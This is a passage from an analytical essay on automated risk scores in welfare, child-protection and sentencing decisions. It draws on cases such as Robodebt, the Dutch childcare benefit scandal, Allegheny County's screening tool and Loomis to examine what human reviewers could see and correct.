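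The public data may also be wrong. Bao, Zhou and colleagues found that datasets of pretrial risk assessments can contain many measurement biases and errors. If a defendant's score doesn't seem to fit their history, the cause may be an error in the research file that the judge never saw. Finding out would require checking the defendant's original answers, which a judge or defence lawyer is better placed to do than a researcher.

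### Accusations without a reviewer

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that between 2013 and 2015 the agency sent tens of thousands of residents automated messages saying they had wrongfully taken benefits. More than 1,000 declared bankruptcy because they could not pay what they were told they owed. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement over false accusations against 3,000 people.

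The agency held claims and employers' reports, and claimants had their own payslips and letters. But when an accusation is automated, nobody has to compare these records before the notice goes out. The first person to look for an error may be the claimant, who has to work out what the agency thinks he did and find papers that may be years old.

Another Michigan agency has since started using an AI tool to check food-assistance payments before issuing them. Its chief operating officer told a state senate subcommittee that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and had found more than $150,000 in "potential" payment errors in about 1,500 of its reviews. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has requested records about the tool's accuracy, particularly for complicated applications and for people whose first language is not English. The dollar figure doesn't show how accurate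 the tool is, because someone has to check each potential error against the applicant's documents to confirm it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which grew out of Centrelink's online matching system, made errors even when the tax record was accurate. The tax office had a person's earnings for the year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. If the person did not supply fortnightly details, the system could spread the total evenly over the period.

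Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $100, the system calculates an overpayment of $200 each time and a total debt of $2,600, even though she owes nothing.

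An official who checked the $13,000 against the tax record would have found that it matched. The tax record did not show when she earned the money, so she needed payslips or bank statements to prove her case. Her employer's payroll records had the same information as those documents, and under the older process a compliance officer could have asked for them. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty International report finds automated risk-profiling systems breach human rights* cites a Royal Commission's 2023 finding that the scheme wrongly accused about 400,000 people of misreporting their income.

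MiDAS and Robodebt issued accusations and debts instead of risk scores, and we can learn little from their failures about how well a reviewer would have done, though they do show what is lost without a reviewer. An official could have cleared the woman in the example by asking for two payslips, but not by rechecking the tax total.

### Who can correct the record?

Allegheny's screeners could compensate for a wrong input by deciding against the score, but the input stayed wrong, and each decision looked like an ordinary disagreement with the tool. A comparison of the stored inputs with recalculated ones eventually revealed the fault, and an agency can run this check routinely on a sample of cases. Screeners could also help by reporting any zero that contradicts a file, if they were able to see the inputs.

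Parents often know that a record is wrong before any official does, for instance if it confuses them with a relative. In Allegheny they had little chance to say so. Families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that the tool had no way to amend past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation's summary of their analysis. A screener who believed a mother's account could disregard the score for that call, but the old entry could raise or lower the score again on the next call.

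Correcting a person's inputs is sometimes not enough, because the formula itself may have been built from bad data. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a formula that set their individual budgets for care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state had built the formula from historical records and at first withheld the formula as a trade secret, so people whose budgets fell could check their own assessments but not the calculation. Once their lawyers obtained the formula and the data, experts found that many of the records were incomplete or wrong. A participant whose own assessment was correct could still receive the wrong budget, and neither she nor an official with her file could have discovered why. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was arbitrary and violated due process.

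## What do caseworkers and judges do with a bare score?

Officials who use a score every day may know as little about its formula as the people in Idaho did before they sued, and they tend to guess at what they don't know. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) documented caseworkers' guesses in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They transcribed videos of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of child maltreatment and decided which to investigate. For a random subset of the reports, the team could see a score from a new tool.

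The tool used 460 predictors to estimate how likely a child was to be placed outside the home within two years. Its screen showed a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, beside a chart of the predicted placement rate at each score. The rate was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and reached 35 per cent at 20. The screen showed no reasons for the score. Teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and only then opened the score. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

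### Middling scores and wrong guesses

When a very high or very low score agreed with the team's view, the caseworkers noted the match and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Scores in the middle frustrated the caseworkers. One team that could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation opened the score, found an 8 and took it as a sign of the same indecision. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

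The chart could have helped caseworkers interpret the score of 8, because it put the child's chance of placement below 5 per cent. But they discussed only the scores, not the rates. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers focused entirely on the large number on the dial, or that the rates differed too little across the middle of the scale to seem useful. Even with the rates, somebody would still have to decide how high a risk justifies an investigation, and nobody in the transcripts proposed a threshold.

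Teams liked to guess the score before they opened it. In one exchange, two caseworkers guessed 8 and 15, and the one who said 8 kept that guess after hearing that the family's history was not too bad. When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. They suspected that it gave too much weight to old events or to parents' drinking, or that it missed the details of the new report.

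The caseworkers correctly assumed that the model did not use the new report, but they often assumed that it counted the parents' criminal records, which they had in front of them. The model used only child-welfare and public-benefit data. One caseworker expected a low score because the only past record was a drink-driving charge, which the model had not counted.

A caseworker who mistakenly thinks the score already includes a father's conviction may give the conviction too little weight, although it is one of the few facts she has that the model lacked. If the score is high, she may also attribute it to the conviction and dismiss a warning that came from the child's own history. The county's three-hour training named the data sources, but some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials. A line on the screen saying that the score excludes criminal records might have worked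 better.

### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions (p = 0.72), but the estimate is imprecise. Given its standard error, the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Even a clear association would have been weak evidence that the scores influenced decisions, because a long family history can raise both the score and a caseworker's concern, even if she never looks at the score.

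The transcripts are more direct evidence, and they contain only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided against investigating a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. The other involved a new allegation of sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case. The team had planned to take no further action, but a score of 20 led it to alert the colleagues handling the open case.

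Both changes were towards more scrutiny. Eiermann and colleagues summarise a similar result from the wider Douglas County trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman. Caseworkers with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no more or less likely to dismiss low-risk ones. The recordings come from the tool's early days in a single county, and the caseworkers knew researchers were filming them.

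### Five years of practice in Allegheny

More experience did not end the guessing. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, which had used its screening tool for about five years, and watched most of them at work. The tool showed screeners either a score or a message that the call required a particular decision. The county had published documents about the model online but told its staff little about it, because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Few interviewees could recall learning which features the model used, and one screener asked the researchers how it worked.

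The staff had found ways to study the tool themselves. They bet on scores before running them and discussed surprising ones with each other. Some ran a score with and without one family member and compared the results. This small experiment can show how much one relative affects the score in a particular case. These methods did not always explain a score. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 although nothing in the inputs seemed to have changed.

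Kawakami and colleagues compared what workers believed with the county's documentation.

| What some workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports about a family raise the score | It did give past reports a positive weight |
| Younger children get higher scores | It did weight infants, toddlers and preschoolers more heavily than teenagers |
| More people on a report mean a higher score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised the score, but more children lowered it |
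| Receiving welfare benefits raises the score | It had stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The new allegation makes little or no difference | It had counted the broad type of allegation since 2018 |

The workers had learned a good deal about the score on their own, but they could not tell which of their beliefs were wrong. One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect it, then added two to an existing case and saw the score rise.

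Such beliefs affected decisions. A screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father, whom the calculation had included by mistake. He was in jail and had no contact with the child. Since there was no other sign of immediate danger, the staff overrode the score. This was sensible if his records had raised the score, but if something else had, the staff dismissed a warning without knowing what it was about. Running the score again without him would have shown whether his records were the cause.

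Staff's beliefs about the model also affected the data they entered. One participant was wary of entering too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly. The county had kept the model's details from staff to prevent such adjustments, but a rough idea of how the model worked was enough to prompt them.

Workers did not always act on their doubts. Some said they followed high scores against their own judgement because they felt watched. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. Others said the score never influenced them, but such statements are weak evidence of how workers use it. One screener who said this later changed a recommendation from no investigation to an investigation in front of the researchers, after seeing a score that was high but did not make an investigation mandatory.

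### Disagreement and the racial gap

Workers who misunderstand parts of a model can still improve on its recommendations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared Allegheny's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
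|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

If we count each child once per report, workers investigated 2,403 fewer Black children than the policy would have, and 407 more white children. A cut-off of 15 gives the tool one of its largest gaps, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20. The comparison uses corrected scores, but workers sometimes saw faulty ones during this period, so some of the apparent disagreement is with scores they never saw.

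Nine of the 13 workers told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they had long records with public services, and too low if they had none. Black families in the county tend to have more such records, so workers who discounted those records would narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race. Workers often didn't need a theory of how the model worked to disagree with it. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, and the screener saw no use in an investigation. The interviews took place in 2021, three years after the decisions, so they suggest reasons for the smaller gap but don't prove them.

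A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were better. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or the county removed the child within two years, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. On this measure, the tool alone would have been right 51.0 per cent of the time, and the workers were right 46.5 per cent of the time. But the designers trained the model to predict outcomes close to these, whereas the workers said they were judging whether a child was safe now. Divorced parents who keep reporting each other can make a screener's decision look wrong when the child was never in danger. The measure also depends on the decisions it is meant to judge, because only the agency can remove a child.

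In court, overrides have had the opposite effect. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Albright of bail hearings at which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. The judges' overrides left a wider racial gap than the recommendations alone would have produced, and a wider one than before judges had the tool. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often judges overrode the recommendations, but the frequency alone wouldn't show whether the overrides narrowed or widened the gap. A judge who has only a score and a recommendation also can't check the addition behind the score, as judges in Maryland could with their worksheets.

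### What the workers wanted to see

Allegheny's workers asked which databases the model used, which relatives had affected a score and by how much, and whether a dead relative could still count. One screener wanted to see the three strongest influences on each score. Others wanted help with scores from 10 to 14, which they generally disregarded, much as the caseworkers in Douglas County did. Some also needed reasons to give the investigating caseworkers, who never saw the score and sometimes complained about being sent.

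Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, discussed ten possible changes to the tool with 12 of these workers. The most popular change would let workers remove a person or a fact from the calculation and see the new score. All eight workers who saw this idea expected it to help. A supervisor wanted to see how a score would change without a father's jail term from ten years earlier. To keep themselves accountable, workers suggested giving supervisors both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change.

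Six of eight liked a screen that would list the factors the model had used beside those it could not consider. Such a list would have corrected the mistake about criminal records in Douglas County. But workers wanted more than the names of the factors. When one of the sample screens showed that a report was the mother's fourth, a screener immediately asked what was in the earlier reports, because they might all concern the same minor incident. The list would therefore need to link to the underlying records.

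Reactions to statistical information were more mixed. Some workers said they would read only the peak of a curve showing a score's uncertainty. They were more interested in a warning that a case was unusual or lacked data. One recalled a child with serious behavioural problems whose score was low because the child had received treatment in another county. Six of nine thought the outcomes of similar past cases would be at least somewhat useful, but a supervisor objected that a neighbour's case had nothing to do with the one in front of her.

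These are opinions about sketches, and the study did not test whether any of the ideas would improve decisions. Douglas County's chart of placement rates went unused, which is a reason for caution. Zytek and colleagues built a working dashboard, Sibyl, to explain scores to social workers. Kawakami and colleagues cite it as a precursor to their broader set of designs.

### A trial in which the score helped

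*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports much better results from a randomised trial in another Colorado county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could consult a score for a random subset of families, and did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions about those families.

Access to the score reduced later hospital stays for injuries by 6 percentage points, or 29 per cent, although teams investigated about as many families either way. It also halved the differences in harm between children of different races, ethnicities, sexes and income levels. Teams without the score investigated Black children much more often than others at similar risk, but those with it investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, with no measurable rise in harm.

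The tool was closely related to those in Allegheny and Douglas County, and the same research group had led the work on it. Grimon and Mills describe a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's risk of removal, based on child-protection records that the workers could already open. They do not mention any reasons being given for individual scores. It is unclear from their introduction whether anything else appeared beside the number, such as the placement rates in Douglas County. Each child had a score, whereas Allegheny's screen displayed only the highest score on a call.

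The tool did not make teams more likely to investigate children with high scores. But when teams had scores, they focused more in their notes on every child on the report, which adult had custody and what was new in the allegation. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on the call. If so, a score can be useful even when decisions do not follow it, and looking for decisions that changed to match a score, as was done in Douglas County, could miss the benefit.

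A bare score can therefore probably help without a case-by-case explanation. But these workers knew more about their model than Allegheny's did. They knew what it included and left out, and they had helped design it. With that knowledge, a worker would know which facts she still had to look for, such as who was living with the child now. The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the score and how much from knowing what went into it. To find out whether reasons for each score would help further, researchers would need a third group of teams that saw those reasons.

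## Which welfare officials could not learn why a person was flagged?

The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims could not see why a model had selected a claim, whereas the Colorado social workers knew what their score counted.

The benefit refunds part of what parents pay for registered childcare, up to 96 per cent for families on low incomes. The state pays it in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a family that received too much must repay the difference. The benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, was part of the tax authority at the time. Its director said the model was meant to avoid large repayments by catching mistakes early.

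Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud in the childcare benefit scandal. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The model was only one part of the scandal. The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected more than 80,000 people who claimed childcare or rent benefit. The state has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal.

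### What the official could see

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a detailed account of the model in July 2020. When a parent applied or reported a change, software calculated a provisional award. Each month, the model scored the applications before the software turned the awards into formal decisions and prepared the payments. The agency held back the highest-scoring applications for an official to check.

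The model learned from past applications that the agency had labelled correct or incorrect. It used several dozen features, including how far the family lived from the childcare. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for each feature, and the total became a score between 0 and 1. An application needed points on several features to score high.

The agency once described the cut-off as the 100 highest-scoring applications, and elsewhere said officials checked nearly everything above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring applications below that. The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications in 80 months, or roughly 325 a month, so 100 cannot have been the usual monthly number.

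An official then had to decide whether the parent was entitled to the money. She could review the details the parent had entered, phone the parent, request documents in writing or invite the parent to the office. But she could not see which features had produced the score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the official "does not know why the system selects a case". Neither finding shows whether she could see the score itself.

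Amnesty International likewise reports that officials received no information about why an application had scored high. Its source is the data protection authority's report, so the two reports are not independent. The finding is still well supported because it rests on the tax authority's own documents and statements.

One of the hidden features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to the agency's director, not being Dutch raised the score, but never enough on its own to make it high. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model used the feature from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the feature since 2013. The tax authority dropped it because it no longer helped predict mistakes.

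Citizenship was a poor proxy for entitlement to the benefit. A Polish mother registered with a Dutch municipality was lawfully resident and could claim it, but the model had no feature for registration or lawful residence. An official checking her claim could see her nationality in the agency's system, but not that it had contributed to the claim being flagged.

### How parents ended up without an answer

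Suppose the model flags a mother largely because her child's nursery is 50 kilometres from her home. An official who knew this could ask her about it and learn that the nursery is next door to her work. Without the reason, the official has to go through the whole application and write to the mother for the contract, the invoices and the bank statements. When the mother calls to ask what is wrong, the official can't tell her, because nobody has found anything wrong yet.

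Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was false or which evidence was missing often got no answer either, and that the tax authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. Amnesty cites the national ombudsman's 2017 report on 232 families and a parliamentary committee's 2020 report. Both cover how parents were treated in the scandal, whether or not the model had selected them.

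The hidden features can explain only part of the agency's failure to give parents reasons. An official who found an unsigned childcare contract knew what the mistake was and could have told the parent. If the agency still refused to explain, showing the official a list of features would have made no difference.

The mistake could also be minor. A missing signature, or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop future payments. The authority had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud-detection methods, which gave it a reason to be strict.

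Officials could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, examined this confusion of error with fraud. As quoted in the agency's study, the report says the model was originally meant to find applications likely to contain mistakes, but its users confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. Someone who sees only that a claim is "high risk" could easily confuse the two.

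The confusion was expensive for parents. Amnesty International describes a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which the authority automatically gave to supposed fraudsters who had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. The agency's study found 3,085 such labels among 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, or about 12 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for rent benefit. The study suggests that the debt threshold may explain the difference, in which case the label reflected the size of a family's debt more than the family's intent.

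Officials other than those who checked applications also used the scores. A team that investigated organised fraud sometimes asked for the scores of people connected to a tip-off, to see whether many were high. Citizenship had contributed to those scores, so it could strengthen a suspicion without anyone mentioning it. The accounting firm PwC later found that this wider use had not directly led the agency to cut or stop benefits.

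### What 2,400 files show

For its 2024 study, the agency drew 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 that officials had checked for other reasons. Staff who had never handled the model's cases recorded what their colleagues had done in each file, and two outside professors validated the design and results. The sample had equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as a reduced, stopped or increased benefit, so its percentages do not describe all the applications the model selected.

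| Files selected by the model | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Official wrote to ask for information | 448 | 423 |
| Letter clearly stated what was needed | 441 | 418 |
| Applicant sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 | 186 |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 | 44 |

Almost all of the letters listed what people had to send, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that parents often could not find out which evidence was missing. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the study examined the first request and Amnesty also describes what happened when parents questioned a decision. A letter can also list the required papers clearly without mentioning what the agency suspects. The mother in the example would know to send her invoices, but not that the distance to the nursery was the issue.

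More troubling, the agency often failed to send reminders. By law, it had to write again if someone did not answer fully, and it could stop the benefit only after the deadline in the second letter had passed. In the sample, officials sent a reminder in only 115 of 407 such cases. In the rest, the study explains, they went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. For some types of case, the agency used a single letter both to remind people and to stop their benefit.

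Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the applications the model selected, but this figure may overstate how often it found mistakes. Some of those applicants may have been entitled to the money and simply failed to send a document. If the agency used their cases to train the model, it counted their claims as incorrect in the training data.

During the review, officials could also flag a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to manual review. They did so in 447 of the 1,200 files that the model had selected. In 62 of these, nearly all of them childcare cases, they recorded no reason, so the next official again could not see why the person was flagged. The agency's instructions did not say clearly when to use the mark. The agency has since tightened them and deleted marks more than a year old.

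The study found no evidence that officials treated the model's cases more harshly than others. Officials telephoned applicants or third parties such as nurseries somewhat more often in the model's cases, in 140 files compared with 83. The clearest difference suggesting harsher treatment was that officials marked 233 of the 600 childcare applicants selected by the model for deviating treatment, compared with 186 of the 600 in the comparison group.

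The comparison is seriously limited because the agency also considered the other group high-risk. For childcare, that group was families with large benefits. For rent, it was people an official had previously marked for deviating treatment, a group that turned out to be unsuitable, according to the study itself. Similar treatment of two suspected groups doesn't show whether either was treated fairly. The study also did not examine whether the model's selections or the officials' decisions were correct.

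Many parents who applied can probably never learn why the model selected them. The agency says it cannot reconstruct the selections, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no documentation of the model's training before March 2016. The officials who handled these parents' claims did not have an explanation either.

The agency permanently shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. That month, the data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the tax authority in December 2021. By the end of 2024, the agency was testing a new model for rent benefit. The agency says that an official must always assess the applications a model selects, but in describing the new model it does not say what the official will be able to see.

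### Rotterdam's unexplained scores

There is much more evidence about how Rotterdam's welfare model calculated its scores than about what officials saw. Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the calculation, but not what appeared on a caseworker's screen. Caseworkers may have seen a score, some reasons or only a name on a list.

After a person was flagged, some officials checked bank statements or proof of address. Others investigated more intensively, with home visits in which they reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a reduced benefit, a large repayment or the loss of the benefit. The people they investigated could not get a meaningful explanation of their scores.

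To find out what raised a score, the journalists copied the training data and changed one characteristic for everybody in the copy, so they could compare, for example, the same people as men and as women. Being a woman made someone 1.25 times as likely to be in the group the city would investigate. Having poor Dutch language skills, which they tested by changing several language features together, made someone about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group. An invented migrant mother with several such characteristics was more than five times as likely to be flagged as her opposite, a single Dutch man.

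None of these characteristics is evidence that someone has broken a rule. A caseworker who knew that someone's poor Dutch had raised their score would have had no document to check and no sensible question to ask. The mother, by contrast, could easily explain the distance to the nursery.

In some cases officials could not have understood even a full list of reasons. The model stored each person's language as a number, and many people had the code 0. These people were over-represented among those with high scores, but Rotterdam admitted it did not know what the code meant.

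Age had by far the largest influence on the scores, and younger people scored higher. Yet only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in the training data were under 27. A sample that matched the city's welfare recipients would have included about 880. This shortage is a known failure condition, and a caseworker who had been told about it would have had good reason to give a young man's score little weight.

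The model was not very accurate for the population as a whole either. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found breaches of the rules, including unintentional ones, in about 21 per cent of cases. The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If this means that investigations of flagged people found breaches 1.5 times as often, about 32 per cent of those people had broken a rule. The other 68 per cent would have been investigated despite having broken none.

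The city had written code to test whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but confirmed that it never used the code. It changed the model's features four times and suspended the system in 2021, after other internal tests revealed bias that it could not remove. The city told the journalists that it wanted a transparent successor that was easy to explain, but declined to share details.

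### Would it have helped to show the reasons?

Amsterdam built its Smart Check pilot to show caseworkers the reasons for a flag, but later dropped the pilot. The Dutch childcare model's scorecard already assigned points to each feature, so the software could have shown officials the three features that contributed most to a claim's score. Such a list would have been approximate, because the features could strengthen or weaken one another's effects. The agency also selected the highest scores each month, so a flag depended partly on who else had applied, which the list would not have shown.

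A list of features would have been useful for those like distance, which point to something an official can check. The effect of displaying "not a Dutch citizen" is much harder to predict. One official might have realised that citizenship was irrelevant to a registered Polish mother's claim and objected to the feature, while another might have taken her citizenship as confirmation that the claim was suspicious. The second reaction was a real danger in this agency, where civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest", according to Amnesty International.

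An official might have learned little from the raw entries in the May 2018 scorecard. In the data protection authority's extract, the value 1 scores 8 points, as does a missing or unknown nationality, and the value 0 scores minus 1. The extract does not explain what 0 and 1 stand for. An official would have needed an explanation of the entries before she could tell whether the model had counted a fact about the applicant or a gap in the records.

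Amnesty's demands have changed. In 2021 it asked the Dutch government to stop using systems with hidden workings for high-risk purposes such as fraud detection, to ban self-learning algorithms from important public decisions, and to give people meaningful information about decisions that affected them. A simple model with visible reasons could have met most of these demands if it did not use nationality or ethnicity.

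In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International now argues that risk profiling, which it defines as assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule, should have no place in policing, migration or social security. In *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, the announcement that accompanied the report in June, Amnesty extends the proposed ban to systems based on simple rules and to cases where a person makes the final decision.

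The main argument is that fraud is too difficult to measure. An agency's records show whom it investigated and what it found, but may not distinguish a lie from a misunderstanding. Rotterdam's training data, for instance, used the label "fraud" for both deliberate and accidental breaches. A model trained on such records identifies people who resemble those the agency has caught before. Amnesty International believes that more data or technical corrections can't solve this, because the records reflect existing inequalities. If Amnesty is right, an accurate list of reasons would only show the official which resemblance led to the flag.

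This argument is stronger for some flags than for others. Amnesty objects to decisions based mainly on group statistics instead of behaviour that concretely indicates fraud. Speaking poor Dutch is plainly a group characteristic. A difference between the wage a man declared and the wage his employer reported is a fact about his own claim, even if a payroll error caused it. An official can check such a discrepancy, and a system that used only discrepancies of this kind might fall outside the definition.

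*Automating Suspicion* also describes harm from systems in Denmark, France and Sweden. The announcement mentions Denmark's benefit-fraud investigations and France's residence permits, and says that a lack of transparency leaves people unable to challenge such systems. It does not say what officials in these countries see when they open a flagged case, so we can't tell from it whether they are as poorly informed as the Dutch officials were.

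### What a flag does before anyone finds a mistake

Agencies reply that a flag is not a decision. In its study, the Dutch agency stresses that officials, never the model, always decided by hand whether someone was entitled to a benefit. It adds that there are far too many applications to check them all, so it has to select some. Rotterdam made a similar case to Lighthouse Reports, saying it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly because the longer a wrong payment continues, the more unpleasant the outcome for the recipient.

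The reply is accurate about who made the decision, but in the Netherlands the flag also had consequences. The agency withheld payment from parents applying for the first time until an official finished the check. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of benefits. That is too broad, because people who already received a benefit kept the old amount while the agency examined a change.

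A family that kept receiving the old amount during a check could still be left short. Suppose a mother goes from two days of work a week to four, and her monthly childcare bill rises from €600 to €1,200. If the state refunds 90 per cent, her benefit should rise from €540 to €1,080. Until the check is over she receives only €540, so she has to find another €540 a month, although she has made no mistake. The agency would pay the arrears once it approved the change, but she has to pay the nursery before then. The study counted letters, calls and objections, but its tables do not show how long people waited.

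The burden of proof also moved to the applicant. An official could stop a flagged parent's benefit over a missing invoice, sometimes without sending the reminder the law required, while a parent the model had not selected might face no consequences for failing to keep the same invoice. In Rotterdam, investigators could come into a flagged person's home. Innocent people had to go through these checks before an official could clear them.

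Applicants had a right to object, and they filed about 3,700 objections and 334 appeals over the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. In the study's sample, 102 of the 1,200 files contained an objection or a request for revision, and the applicant succeeded in 65 of those. This success rate suggests that many decisions could not withstand review. The low number of objections is harder to interpret, because some people will have accepted that they had made a mistake, while others may not have known what to dispute.

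Until 2021, Rotterdam also chose some people at random and others for investigations of a particular theme. An official can fully and truthfully explain the choice to someone picked at random, and has no reason to suspect her before opening the file. On the earlier assumption about the model's accuracy, 1,000 random investigations would find about 210 breaches, about a third fewer than the model's 315. Some of those breaches would be honest mistakes, and the city would still have to investigate 790 people who had done nothing wrong.

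## How do vendors and screens keep information from reviewers?

The Dutch tax authority itself had the scorecard behind its childcare model but did not show its officials the reasons for a flag. In other cases, a vendor has the information and refuses to release it, or the agency never asked for it when it bought the tool. The remedy depends on the cause. If the agency already has the information, it can add it to the reviewer's screen, but if a vendor is withholding it, it may take a court order to get it.

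### How a trade-secret claim works

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union used a definition of trade secrets with three conditions: people in the trade do not generally know the information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A public-records ruling by the Texas Attorney General uses an older American definition, which covers any formula or compilation of information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it. The weights in a scoring formula can easily meet either test, but a claimant's wage can't because the vendor got it from somebody else.

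A vendor typically licenses the scores or the software and keeps the formula to itself. When an outsider asks how a score was calculated, the agency can answer that the formula is the vendor's secret or that it doesn't have it. Houston's school district gave both answers when teachers asked about their ratings. A reviewer who works at such an agency knows no more about the formula than the outsider does.

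The third condition gives vendors a reason to be careful even with customers, since a formula that circulates freely is no longer secret. But a vendor can share the formula with people who have promised confidentiality and still keep its protection. EU law allows such limited sharing in trade-secret litigation, where a court may restrict a document to a few people, close a hearing and publish a redacted judgment, as long as at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers have access.

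### What the judge saw of COMPAS

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. According to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge received a report with a COMPAS risk assessment attached. Three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, showed a high risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. The assessment also listed 21 questions and answers, including that Loomis had 12 earlier arrests.

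The judge could have checked the count of 12 arrests against the criminal record. But because Northpointe kept the weights secret, he could not have known whether a count of 10 would have changed any of the risk scores. A defence expert testified that judges did not know which population the tool compared a defendant with, or even which state that population came from.

The lawyers also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis argued that the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. If a man and a woman gave identical answers, the man would get the higher score on Loomis's account, but the woman might on the state's, because her record would be more unusual among women. A judge needs to know which account is right to interpret a high bar on the COMPAS chart.

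The appeal judges were no better informed. Justice Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason, so the vendor was not solely responsible for the judges' lack of information.

The court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It ruled that the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be safely supervised in the community. A judge who considers them must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must now warn the judge that:

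- the vendor has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how the tool weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
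- the developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court said the list of warnings should change as new evidence appears. The warnings are the same for every defendant, so they can make a judge trust all scores less but can't help her tell a wrong score from a right one.

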